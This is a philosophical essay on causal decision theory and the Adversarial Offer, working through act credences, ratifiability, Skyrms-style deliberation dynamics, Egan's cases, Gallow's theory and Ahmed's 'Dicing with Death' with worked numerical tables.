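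On their reading, Joyce differs from Ramsey mainly in terminology. Joyce calls a growing inclination to act a belief that makes itself true, whereas Ramsey calls it an intention and not yet a belief. Both think that a deliberator may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, also answer Hájek's complaint that credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it through. Reporting her credence as 75% would be misleading, but no other figure is available yet. Anyone who takes time to revise an opinion has such gaps, so finding them in deliberation should not be surprising. They allow that one could also describe Marple as keeping her 75%, marked as under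 review.

This explains much of the dispute between Levi and his critics, who largely agree about what bets can measure. It doesn't settle what the buyer should do. She needs odds on the boxes before she can apply CDT, and a figure from her phone, or one marked as under review, would serve just as well as a credence in Ramsey's sense. Ignoring the evidence about her own likely choice would mean ignoring her best evidence about which box is empty.

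### What the thesis means for the boxes

Suppose again that the buyer is sure to buy one of the boxes, that the seller is right with probability r, and that a wrong forecast always names the other box. Then

P(forecast box 1) = r × c + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

and solving for c gives

c = (P(forecast box 1) − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If the forecast is 75% reliable (r = 0.75) and the buyer is 60% confident that it was box 1, then her credence in buying box 1 is c = (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.7. Rabinowicz gives the general form of this equation, which applies to any event that is probabilistically dependent on the act. So anyone who denies that the buyer has a credence in buying box 1 must also deny that she has a probability for the forecast, and therefore for either box being full. Without that probability, CDT's formula can't be used to calculate the value of a purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof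 that CDT always recommends buying doesn't apply either, because it starts from her credences about the forecast.

The one exception is when the seller is only guessing, so that r is 0.5 and the bottom line of the equation is zero. The probability that he forecast box 1 is then one half, whatever c is, so she can assign odds to the boxes without any opinion about her own choice. On the strong thesis, she can no longer do this if the seller has any skill.

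Hájek counts this kind of spread against the thesis. He imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the thesis is right, he can have no credence that she will be worried while he is deciding. The boxes are a stranger example, because the seller filled them yesterday. A well-informed bystander may be 60% confident that the seller predicted box 1. The thesis also implies that the buyer can't adopt that figure, however much she trusts the bystander, because it would make her 70% confident that she will buy box 1.

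Levi accepts consequences of this sort. He thinks that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because it requires probabilities for the forecast, and these would imply probabilities for the choice. He thinks people should value each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. If the seller's 75% accuracy means a 0.75 probability that he predicted whichever box she buys, each purchase is worth −$0.25 by this standard, as under EDT, so she can decline to buy without assigning a value to c.

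But if it means that 75% of his forecasts of each box come true, she can't work out the value of a purchase without odds on the forecast. If she believes that he is 75% accurate in both senses, she has an act credence whether she wants one or not. Rabinowicz points out that the two sets of conditional probabilities together determine it. Here they give two equations:

c = 0.25 + 0.5 × P(forecast box 1)

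P(forecast box 1) = 0.25 + 0.5 × c

The only solution is c = 0.5.

A buyer who accepts the strong thesis and keeps CDT can therefore say that CDT does not recommend buying. But it doesn't recommend refusing either, and she has to do one or the other. If she buys a box on a whim and the seller predicts this as accurately as her other choices, she still loses 25 cents on average.

### Letting the credence take every value

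She might get some advice by replacing the missing number with a range. A credence is imprecise when it takes a set of probabilities to represent it instead of a single one. Rabinowicz uses the full set, from 0 to 1, to represent someone with no determinate probability for an event. If c can be anything from 0 to 1, the CDT values of the boxes have ranges too:

| Credence c that she will buy box 1 | CDT value of box 1 | CDT value of box 2 | Refusing |
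|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| Lowest value | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |

She now needs a rule for choosing between ranges. For his betting arrangement, Rabinowicz borrows one from a 1982 paper by Gärdenfors and Sahlin, under which she chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. She refuses both boxes under this rule. Allowing for the chance that she will refuse makes no difference, because the worst case for each box is still that she is certain to buy it.

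In that worst case, a box's CDT value equals its EDT value. If the prize is X dollars, both are (1 − r) × X − $1, which is also the buyer's average gain or loss. So in this game, a buyer who knows the seller's accuracy and follows the worst-case rule will refuse to buy whenever the seller would profit on average.

A drawback of the rule is that she refuses even though one of the boxes is better whatever the value of c. Refusing is therefore not her best option under any probability she allows, and a causal decision theorist who refuses on these grounds has given up maximising expected value.

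The protection also depends on her range for c extending below one-sixth and above five-sixths. Suppose the buyer looks at her past choices and narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.8. Box 2 is then worth at least $0.65 to her, and she buys it. Gärdenfors and Sahlin meant their rule to cover only probabilities reliable enough to take seriously, so on their version, learning about herself could expose her to the seller again. Levi would not allow her even the wide range, since he thinks no probabilities for her own options are permissible.

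The same caution would make her turn down a generous seller. Suppose he still charges $1 and is still right with probability 0.75, but puts $3 in the box he expects her to buy and nothing in the other. Buying either box would then earn her 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 on average. The CDT values are the same as before with the boxes swapped, so each box is again worth −$0.25 at worst. Under the worst-case rule, she refuses and gives up the average gain.

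## Self-forecasts that change during deliberation

A buyer may revise her credence about which box she will buy while she deliberates. Suppose she starts 90% sure that she will buy box 1. CDT then values box 1 at −$0.10 and box 2 at $1.10, so she prefers box 2. If she usually does what she prefers, noticing this preference gives her evidence that she will buy box 2. Her credence that she will buy box 1 should then fall, and she has to recalculate the boxes' values because they depend on that credence. Deliberational CDT, unlike orthodox CDT, requires her not to act on her evaluation until her credence and the values stop changing.

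### Options that are still best once chosen

An agent can test an option by asking whether it is ratifiable, meaning that it is still best once she supposes that she will choose it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. His theory was a form of EDT, and he had come to think that it gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. He hoped that requiring the chosen act to be ratifiable would rule out such answers without bringing causation into the theory.

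Jeffrey gave no exact definition. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, supplies one, but he needs a causal judgement to do it, because someone has to say which facts lie outside the decision maker's influence. With S for those facts, as before, the value of an option B on the supposition that she chooses A is

CDT value of B, supposing A = Σ P(S | A) × v(B, S)

An option A is ratifiable if no other option has a higher value on the supposition that you choose A. This test values every option using the probabilities conditional on choosing A. A therefore gets its usual EDT value, but another option B may not, because EDT would value B using the probabilities conditional on choosing B.

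Consider an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. If we suppose that she will take one box, the expected value of taking one box is $990,000 and that of taking both is $991,000. If we suppose that she will take both, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Only taking both boxes is ratifiable, meaning that it has the highest expected value on the supposition that she will choose it.

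The next table shows why no option in the Adversarial Offer passes the test. As before, a wrong forecast about someone who buys a box is that they would buy the other one, and wrong forecasts about someone who refuses are split evenly between the boxes.

| She supposes that she will | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy box 1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 | $0 |
| buy box 2 | $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
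| refuse | $1.625 | $1.625 | $0 |

A ratifiable option would have the highest value in its own row, and none does.

Suppose a buyer will learn something before she acts, perhaps only by thinking, and will update her credences on it in the standard way. She is sure that she will then choose an option with the highest CDT value, and she knows which option she would choose in each case, including how she would break a tie. Skyrms proves that she must already be certain of choosing a ratifiable option.

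The box example shows why. Suppose some of the things she might learn would lead her to buy box 1. In each of those cases, box 1 must look at least as good as box 2, so it must also be at least as good on average over all of them. But that average is the comparison in the first row of the table, where box 2 is $1.50 better. So if she believes the seller is 75% accurate, she must be unsure that she will follow CDT to the end, or unsure which option she would take when she does. Skyrms remarks that such self-knowledge "flirts with paradox", using the example of a "mean demon" who predicts her act and arranges for that act to be the one that costs her money.

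### Revising the forecast step by step

If no option passes the test, deliberation may still settle while the person is undecided. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) models a deliberating person by her act credences, which are her credences that she will choose each option. He calls these her state of indecision. The value of this state is the average of her options' CDT values, weighted by her act credences. At each step she raises her credence in options that are better than her present state and lowers it in the rest.

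*Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's model, gives an exact rule. Call the amount by which an option's value exceeds the value of the present state its excess, and count it as zero if the option is no better than the present state. Then

New credence in A = (k × old credence in A + excess of A) / (k + sum of all the excesses)

where k is a constant that sets the speed. The larger it is, the more slowly she changes her mind.

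Take the buyer who is 90% sure of box 1, with k = 10:

Value of her present state: 0.9 × (−$0.10) + 0.1 × $1.10 = $0.02

Excess of box 2: $1.10 − $0.02 = $1.08

Excess of box 1: zero, since −$0.10 is less than $0.02

New credence in buying box 1: (10 × 0.9 + 0) / (10 + 1.08) = 0.81

At 0.81, box 1 is worth about 3 cents and box 2 about 97 cents. Box 2 is still better, though by less than before, so the next change is smaller.

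| Steps taken | Credence in buying box 1 | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of her present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −$0.10 | $1.10 | $0.02 |
| 1 | 0.81 | $0.03 | $0.97 | $0.21 |
| 2 | 0.75 | $0.12 | $0.88 | $0.31 |
| 5 | 0.66 | $0.26 | $0.74 | $0.43 |
| 10 | 0.59 | $0.37 | $0.63 | $0.48 |
| 20 | 0.53 | $0.45 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Resting point | 0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

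The process stops at one half, where neither box is better than the other. She never gives any credence to refusing along the way, because refusing is worth nothing and her present state is always worth more.

Refusing is the only choice that would cost her nothing, but someone who starts out certain that she will refuse still ends up in the same place. Each box looks $1.625 better than her present state, so after one step her credence in refusing falls to 10 / 13.25, or about 0.75, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

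The speed of adjustment and the exact rule make little difference in this case. With k = 1, the credence of the buyer who was 90% sure she would choose box 1 falls to 0.43 in the first step, then moves back towards one half. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the example of a rule that multiplies each act credence by the ratio of the option's value to the value of the present state. This rule needs positive values, so suppose the buyer counts the dollar she walked in with, which makes the boxes worth $0.90 and $2.10 and her present state $1.02. Her credence in box 1 then falls from 0.9 to 0.79 in one step and again settles at one half. Joyce regards the step-by-step story as a dispensable aid and thinks the equilibrium is what matters.

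The equilibrium also does not depend on the two boxes being identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version in which box 1 always contains an extra cent. A buyer whose credence that she will choose box 1 is one half would then prefer that box. But as her credence rises, the box's expected value falls, and she settles at a credence of about 0.503, where the two boxes have equal expected value.

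At the resting point, each box looks worth $0.50 more than its price, although its expected net value conditional on her buying it is still −$0.25. Deliberation has raised the deal's apparent gain from $0.02 to $0.50, but she still loses an average of $0.25 when she deals with this seller.

### Regret and Egan's cases

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) gives one reason to wait for a resting point before acting. Arntzenius borrows a maxim from Édith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien": a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He turns part of this maxim into the principle that, if only new evidence will change how desirable she finds an option, its desirability now should equal the average of the values she expects it to have later.

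EDT breaks the principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's small version, Mary can take only box A, which holds $10 or nothing, or both A and box B, which holds $1. If the predictor is 90% reliable, then under EDT the expected value is $9 for taking A alone and $2 for taking both. But Mary knows that if she is shown the contents, taking both will look $1 better whatever she sees.

CDT satisfies the principle, and so does the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. When she is 90% sure she will buy box 1, she values box 2 at $1.10. This is the average, weighted by her probabilities, of the $1.25 it will seem worth if she buys box 1 and the −$0.25 it will seem worth if she buys box 2 (0.9 × $1.25 − 0.1 × $0.25). Satisfying the principle does not prevent her from regretting buying box 2, because she buys it only in the cases where its value drops. Arntzenius treats this instability as a further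 problem for CDT, and he developed a deliberational theory to escape it.

Forbidding regrettable choices would not work. Joyce distinguishes a strong ban, which forbids any choice a person knows she will regret, from a weak ban, which forbids such a choice only if she has an alternative she wouldn't regret. The buyer would regret any of her three options, including refusal, since once she has refused she thinks that both boxes are probably full. The strong ban therefore rules out all three options, and the weak ban rules out none.

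Joyce's reason for waiting comes from his defence of CDT against cases that Andy Egan published in 2007. In one of them, Murder Lesion, a woman is aiming a gun at a tyrant. If she shoots and kills him, a golden age follows, worth 10. If she shoots and misses, he has her tortured, worth −10. If she doesn't shoot, nothing changes, worth 0. In Joyce's version, 30% of people like her have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also emboldens them, so 70% of people with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it.

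With these figures, 28% of people shoot, and three-quarters of those who do have the lesion. CDT applied to her starting credences gives

Shoot: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

Refrain: 0

Given that she shoots, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.75, so shooting has an expected value of −5. Egan concludes that CDT wrongly requires her to shoot, and that refraining is the only rational choice.

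Joyce rejects both claims. He agrees that under CDT she should evaluate shooting at 4 when she starts to deliberate, but he thinks she should act on an evaluation only if it meets two conditions. It must take account of all the available evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do, and it must be compatible with her being confident that she will do what it ranks highest. Her first evaluation fails both conditions, since it ranks shooting highest while giving her only a 28% chance of shooting. Once she expects to shoot, she has reason to think that she has the lesion. An evaluation that favours refraining fails for the opposite reason. Both conditions are met only when she thinks she is as likely as not to have the lesion, so that shooting and refraining are each worth 0. She may then do either.

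His conditions apply to the buyer in the same way. At 0.9 she ranks box 2 first only because she thinks she probably won't buy it, so the conditions don't allow her to act on that ranking. At one half they allow her to act on her ranking, and because she ranks the boxes equally, she can also be sure that whichever one she buys will be one she ranks highest.

Joyce compares an agent's final act credences to a "mixed strategy" in game theory, which can be understood as one player's uncertainty about what another will do. While the agent deliberates, her act credences are predictions of her behaviour. At the resting point, Joyce takes them to measure how strongly she is motivated towards each option, and if the options are tied, she just picks one. Picking has a smaller role in Arntzenius's version. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz describes it as a theory of what credences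 a person should have about her act when deliberation ends. He finds this unsatisfying because he wants decision theory to connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, not just with further beliefs about behaviour.

The model also doesn't specify what else should change when act credences do. What Joyce calls free updating keeps the probability of a state given an act fixed. In Murder Lesion, the agent's credence in shooting then settles at 0.6. Constrained updating keeps the probability of an act given a state fixed, because she accepts that the lesion affects how people choose and does not think herself an exception. Her credence in shooting then settles at 0.4. Joyce leans towards constrained updating for this case but admits that he has no principled argument against free updating.

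The box calculations used free updating, which suits a seller who is right with probability 0.75 whichever box she buys. If instead three-quarters of his forecasts of each box come true, constrained updating is more natural. Her credence in buying box 1 must then lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so she could never have been 90% sure of buying it, but the resting point is still one half.

Philosophers disagree about whether this defence succeeds. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's cases compelling and offers a new theory that stays as close to CDT as those cases allow. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the proposal defended by Arntzenius and David Wallace depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Joyce's account answers the charge that CDT requires her to shoot,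 but it still permits her to shoot, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition that she must not will object to that too. At the resting point, she is also in much the same position as the buyer. She values shooting at 0, yet on the supposition that she shoots, it is worth −5 under free updating and −7.5 under constrained updating.

### Whether anyone holds orthodox CDT

If Joyce is right about what CDT requires, critics who apply it to a person's starting credences are attacking a different theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the credences the buyer holds before she takes her own decision into account, and they call their offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. Schwarz says he knows of nobody who has defended a theory that lets a person choose an act while knowing, at the time of choice, that another act is guaranteed to be better. He suggests calling such a theory "strawman CDT".

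The philosopher Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, thinks that orthodox CDT is a real position but that Schwarz has misdescribed it. On his account, an option is permissible at a given time under orthodox CDT if and only if it has the highest expected value at that time, whether before, during or after deliberation. The credences a person has before deliberating therefore get no special weight. Deliberational CDT instead counts only the values an option has at equilibrium. Gallow names Armendt as a published defender of the orthodox view, and says he has heard people in conversation defend the version based on starting credences.

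Schwarz accepts this description with a reservation. He thinks that what is permissible at an earlier time has no practical importance, because the agent's credences may change before she acts. He would say that orthodox CDT permits only acts with the highest expected value at the end of deliberation.

The dispute is partly about which view to call "orthodox", but it also affects what the buyer may do. On the version based on starting credences, a buyer who is 90% sure she will buy box 1 should buy box 2, and may do so at once. On Gallow's description, she loses that permission as soon as she is confident she will buy box 2, while on Schwarz's she never had a permission that mattered.

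None of these versions recommends refusing. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that some box always looks better to her than refusing, whatever her credences, so this holds at every moment of her deliberation, including the last. Schwarz can fairly say that CDT doesn't endorse her buying any particular box, but it doesn't endorse refusing either.

### Leaving act credences out of the calculation

Gallow has a different remedy. He thinks the instability of causal decision theory (CDT) shows that it leaves out information the agent could have used from the start. A man who follows CDT and decides to go to Aleppo then treats that decision as a reason to reconsider, although he could have known before deciding that going there would be evidence that Death is there too.

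In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of news that an act can bring. The first is evidence about how good things already are, such as whether the million is in the opaque box. Gallow agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person should ignore this. The second is evidence about how much the act will improve on the alternatives, which he thinks a person should take into account.

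On Gallow's theory, an agent with two options asks how each would compare with the other if she chose it. In his version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death foresees a trip to Damascus with probability 0.9 but a trip to Aleppo with probability only 0.6. If she goes to Aleppo, she will think Aleppo worth 4 and Damascus 6, a shortfall of 2. If she goes to Damascus, she will think Damascus worth 1 and Aleppo 9, a shortfall of 8. Gallow recommends Aleppo because its shortfall is smaller. Each figure assumes that she has chosen a particular city, so the recommendation doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to choose it. Under orthodox CDT, however, she should go to Damascus if she is more than 80% confident of going to Aleppo.

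With more options, she compares them in pairs and lists the resulting preferences from strongest to weakest. She then works down the list and strikes out any preference that would form a circle with the stronger ones above it. Gallow adapted the procedure from a voting rule.

He argues that a theory without this independence can be sensitive to trivial details. Suppose a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted a traveller would choose, with the same accuracies as Death. If the traveller thinks both cities are equally likely destinations, orthodox CDT recommends Damascus. But if five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and the traveller initially thinks each road is equally likely, the traveller's credence in going to Aleppo is five-sixths, and orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo.

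The forecast someone starts with can affect where her deliberation ends. In a case from Skyrms that Gallow discusses, she chooses one of three shells, and one of them always has $1 under it. If a perfect predictor expected her to choose that shell, there is nothing under the other two. If he expected her to choose one of the others, that shell has $9 under it and the remaining one has $10. Only the $1 shell is ratifiable. In Skyrms's model, if she starts out at least 90% sure that she will choose it, with the rest of her credence split evenly, she moves towards certainty that she will. If she starts out giving equal credence to all three shells, she ends up undecided between the other two, either of which will bring her $9. Gallow's theory favours those two shells whatever her starting forecast, although neither is ratifiable. Many causal decision theorists would find the theory unacceptable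 because, in a few unusual cases, it permits an option that another option beats in every state.

Gallow's theory protects the chooser in the Frustrater, where she must choose one of two boxes or an envelope. In his version, the envelope holds $40, and the predictor is 80% reliable and puts $40 in each box if he expects her to take the envelope. If she chooses a box, she expects it to contain $26 less than the envelope. If she chooses the envelope, she expects it to contain only $2 less than either box. The theory therefore recommends the envelope, which orthodox CDT never does.

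Gallow's rule doesn't protect the buyer from the seller. If she buys a box, she expects to be 25 cents worse off than if she had refused. If she refuses, she expects to be $1.625 worse off than if she had bought either box, because she then thinks the seller probably put money in both. The expected shortfall is larger for refusing, so the rule ranks buying either box above it. The rule treats the boxes alike, and she loses 25 cents on average whichever she buys.

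This verdict depends on what the seller puts in the boxes when he expects a refusal. If he put only $1 in each, refusing would fall just 12.5 cents short of buying a box, and Gallow's rule would tell her to refuse, even though the average loss from buying would be the same. Leaving out her credences about her own choice makes the rule's advice stable, but the advice still doesn't depend on whether buying loses money.

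### A stable forecast and a better one

The deliberational buyer's forecast may also be sensible. If buyers like her buy each box half the time, a credence of one half matches that frequency. The seller still makes money because he correctly predicts which box she will buy three times out of four, while her credence is one half whichever box she goes on to buy.

Reaching equilibrium would keep her from losing money on average only if it made her harder to predict. With a $3 prize, a buyer breaks even on average when the seller is right two times in three. If the seller could foresee firm decisions but could only guess what an undecided buyer would choose, he would be right about her half the time, and she would gain the 50 cents she expects on average. But nothing in Skyrms's updating rule makes her less predictable. The rule updates her credences about the act, and the seller may have evidence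 that those credences don't reflect.

Schwarz argues that a predictor who can foresee how indecision gets resolved can upset the equilibrium. Skyrms values a state of indecision at the average of its options. In Death in Damascus, with death at −10 and survival at 0, being evenly torn between the two cities is therefore worth −5. But if Death can foresee which city the man will end up choosing, the man is sure to die, and his indecision is worth −10. Either city, at −5, then looks better than remaining undecided, so indecision is not a stable equilibrium.

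By the same reasoning, if the seller predicts undecided buyers as accurately as other buyers, being torn between the boxes is worth −$0.25, not $0.50. Each box then looks 75 cents better than indecision, and refusing looks 25 cents better. No option is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. Gallow replies to Schwarz that a deliberational theorist should not count indecision as an option, because if she did, her theory would both require and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that it isn't an option, but thinks that any theory that can end in indecision must account for the cost of indecision.

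He is unsure what to say about problems without an equilibrium. They might be dilemmas in which every choice is irrational, or cases about which decision theory is silent or indeterminate, or they might need a backup rule, which he sketches tentatively. He is tempted to say that indecision is sometimes the worse mistake. Suppose Death always foresaw the outcome of indecision but foresaw straight decisions only 60% of the time. A man who simply chose a city would have a 40% chance of surviving, while one who deliberated until he was evenly split between the cities would have no chance. A seller with the same accuracies would lose 20 cents on average to a buyer who made a straight choice of box, but would take the whole dollar from a buyer who reached the resting point and then picked.

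## Ties, indecision and coin tosses

When a buyer finishes deliberating with a probability of one half on taking each box, each looks worth $0.50 more than its price. She will still end up with box 1, box 2 or neither, and her tie-breaker determines which, because her evaluation of the boxes and her forecast of her own choice do not. The seller's profit therefore depends on how well he can predict her tie-breaker.

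She might break ties by a fixed rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of alphabetical order, under which box 1 wins every tie. She might also have a habit she hasn't noticed. Perhaps she has reached for the nearer item in 80% of past ties. She would then call the boxes equally likely, but someone who had watched her shop would not. Her indecision might also end without any rule or habit, as when a person hesitates between two doors and finally walks through one. Or she might toss a coin and follow the result.

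Write r for the probability that the seller forecasts the box she ends up buying. That box is full with probability 1 − r, so her average result is

(1 − r) × $3 − $1 = $2 − $3r

| How she breaks the tie | Her credence in buying box 1 | Seller's accuracy r | Her average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical order, which the seller knows | 0.5 | 1 | −$1.00 |
| A habit, 80% regular, which the seller has noticed | 0.5 | 0.8 | −$0.40 |
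| Indecision whose outcome he foresees three times in four | 0.5 | 0.75 | −$0.25 |
| Indecision or a coin whose outcome he can only guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | +$0.50 |

Her credence is the same in every row.

Her credence that she will buy box 1 can stay at one half only while she doesn't know how she breaks ties. If she knows that she chooses box 1 in a tie, she can infer when she reaches one that she will buy box 1, which makes box 2 look better and ends the tie. If she discovers that she has a habit of taking the nearer box in a tie with probability 0.8, she expects to do so again, and this also ends the tie.

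The buyer may also not be entitled to her ignorance of her habit, because Joyce requires her to consider all the available evidence before acting. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2012) compares someone who decides too early to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has face down. A buyer who could learn of her habit by recalling a few purchases is in a similar position, because the habit is evidence about which box is empty.

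### The undecided agent as a chance device

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats indecision as a way of randomising. He describes Death in Damascus as a game against Death in which dying is worth −100 and a reprieve 0. Deliberation leaves a man who follows causal decision theory stuck at a probability of one half for each city. If his reasoning really shapes his intentions, Harper says, he has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he were forced to choose, or chose on a whim, he would have an objective chance of one half of going to each city, without needing a coin.

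Game theory favours this even mixture because it gives the man −50 on average whichever city Death picks. If he chose Damascus with 60% probability and Death knew it, Death would wait there and the man's average would fall to −60. Harper then adds 5 to both outcomes in Damascus because the man could visit his mother there. EDT now recommends staying in Damascus, but the even mixture is still the best one in the game and guarantees an average of −47.5.

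The guarantee depends on Harper's explicit assumption that Death can predict which mixture the man adopts but not how the chance device turns out, whether the device is a coin or the man's own mind. The assumption is easier to accept for a coin than for a mind, because an undecided man's inability to tell which way he will go is no reason to think that nobody else can.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, defends CDT partly by asking what the theory recommends to someone who has reached this point. Lu finds that causal decision theorists disagree. Harper permits only the mixture, while Joyce also permits the man to pick either city by any arbitrary tie-breaker. Joyce's view therefore permits the buyer to settle her tie alphabetically if she doesn't foresee doing so, and she could then lose a full dollar to a seller who did foresee it. Harper's view would forbid her from settling it that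 way, provided that people can make themselves into chance devices.

### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed built an objection to CDT around this in a 2014 article, *Dicing with Death*. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo, or pay a small fee and let a coin decide. Death has very probably foreseen where he will go if he decides for himself but cannot foresee the coin. Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee d, and let p be the man's credence that Death is in Damascus. Then CDT gives

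Stay: 10 × (1 − p)

Go to Aleppo: 10 × p

Toss the coin: 5 − d

CDT's values for the two cities add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. Tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, so CDT never recommends it, however small the fee. EDT values each city at about 0, because Death is probably waiting there, and recommends the coin at any fee below about 5. Ahmed thinks tossing is obviously right and concludes that CDT is false.

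In a blog post that borrows Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that CDT leaves the man undecided rather than telling him to go to either city. The man's prospects then depend on whether Death can foresee how his indecision will resolve. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee this but not how the coin will land. Schwarz works through all four combinations of what Death can and can't foresee.

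| What Death can foresee | Average for a follower of CDT who stays undecided | Average for a follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision resolves | 5 | 5 − d, by tossing |
| The coin only | 5 | 0, in either city |
| How indecision resolves, but not the coin | 0 | 5 − d, by tossing |
| Both | 0 | 0, in either city |

CDT does better in two rows and worse in one, and Schwarz takes the first two rows to be counterexamples to EDT. The second row is weaker evidence against EDT than it seems, because EDT ranks the two cities equally there. An agent who follows EDT may therefore be undecided too, and if Death can't predict which city she will choose, she also survives half the time. An unpredictable way of breaking the tie helps an agent whichever theory she follows.

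The third row is Ahmed's case. Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision here. Because Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end, being undecided is worth 0, but to the undecided man either city looks worth 5 and the coin toss 5 − d. Settling on a city doesn't help, because the other city then looks better. If he is sure he will toss the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he may as well go straight to one and save the fee. No choice or state of indecision is therefore stable.

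Schwarz then raises the fee, so that the man loses his arms if he tosses the coin. If he is confident that he will toss it, he seems to have the same chance of surviving if he goes straight to Aleppo, and he would keep his arms. So tossing the coin looks like a mistake too. Schwarz suspects that people are drawn to the coin because they assume that one of the options must be rational and can see that going to either city isn't.

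The example explains why a man who was sure he would toss the coin would be tempted to skip the toss. But if he gave in to the temptation, he would go straight to a city, and Death is very good at foreseeing that. Schwarz concedes a good part of what Ahmed wanted, since he allows that unstable states can still be ranked by how good they are for the person in them, and that deciding to toss the coin ranks highest.

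### Whether anyone could foresee how indecision ends

Lu doubts that Ahmed's case is coherent, asking how Death could know where the man will end up if the man himself can't. Lu considers two explanations. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behaviour, but the man has never met Death before, so his past contains nothing comparable. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning, but that reasoning ends in an even balance, so the simulation would stop there too.

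Neither argument protects the buyer. People often break ties, such as between identical tins on a shelf, and if she tends to take the nearer one, an observer could notice this long before anyone offers her a box. A simulation that copied only her reasoning would stop at the tie, but one that copied the whole person would also copy whatever breaks it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an exact copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically would in principle be enough to predict it.

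Lu also argues that even if the case is coherent, the wish to toss the coin comes from a confusion. In Lu's example, a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by reading the kicker's face and muscles. The kicker has a gadget that randomises her shot at the last moment but leaves a small scar on her hand. If the keeper is still watching her, she should use it. If he instead makes his prediction as she steps onto the pitch and dives with his eyes closed, his dive no longer depends on what she does, so Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her score. In Lu's view, people who favour the coin are unknowingly thinking of the keeper who watches, although Death is like the one who dives with his eyes closed.

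Some kickers who want the gadget may not realise that the second keeper's dive is already settled. But if he stops 99% of ordinary shots and only half of the randomised ones, a kicker can understand this and still want to be among those who used the gadget. Causal decision theorists will answer as they do about Newcomb's problem. Lu does so, conceding that they fare badly here but blaming the situation they faced. Soares and Levinstein instead think that Ahmed's case exposes a gap in causal decision theory's account of how outcomes depend on choices, and they offer functional decision theory to fill it.

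### What being undecided is worth to the buyer

Plommer uses an example to explain why the value of indecision need not be the average of its options. You are about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter. A coin toss has settled whether both are cats or both are dogs, but you don't know which. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species, and either side of the bet is fair. But your friend adds a rule: if Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. You are now certain to lose, although each bet is fair on its own. Averaging the two bets gives the wrong value because the side you are assigned is correlated with Tim's species.

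The buyer at one half can make the same mistake. Each box by itself looks worth $0.50 to her, so being evenly torn between them seems to be worth $0.50 too. This is correct only if how she breaks the tie is independent of the seller's forecast. When the forecast is 75% accurate, the two aren't independent, and being torn is worth −$0.25, which is less than any of her options seems to be worth.

The seller doesn't need to be nearly that accurate to make indecision unstable. If he foresees her ties with probability r, being undecided is worth $2 − $3r to her. Each box looks worth $0.50, so indecision is stable only if r is no more than one half. If he foresees her ties 55% of the time, being undecided is worth $0.35. She still gains on average, but each box looks $0.15 better than being undecided, and she has no stable position.

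Schwarz applies both points to the Adversarial Offer. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will resolve, she should stay undecided, and she will do better than followers of EDT, who decline the offer and get nothing. If the seller can foresee it, the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz adds that refusing is still intuitively better than buying. Refusing is better financially, but Schwarz doesn't derive this verdict from CDT, and he allows that someone might instead say that the norms of rationality don't settle the case.

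### When nothing is stable

Harper called cases in which no act is ratifiable "genuinely pathological" and was content with a theory that makes no recommendation in them. Halpern (2018) objects in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that such cases can arise merely because randomising has some disutility, and that this is not pathological, since randomising takes mental effort.

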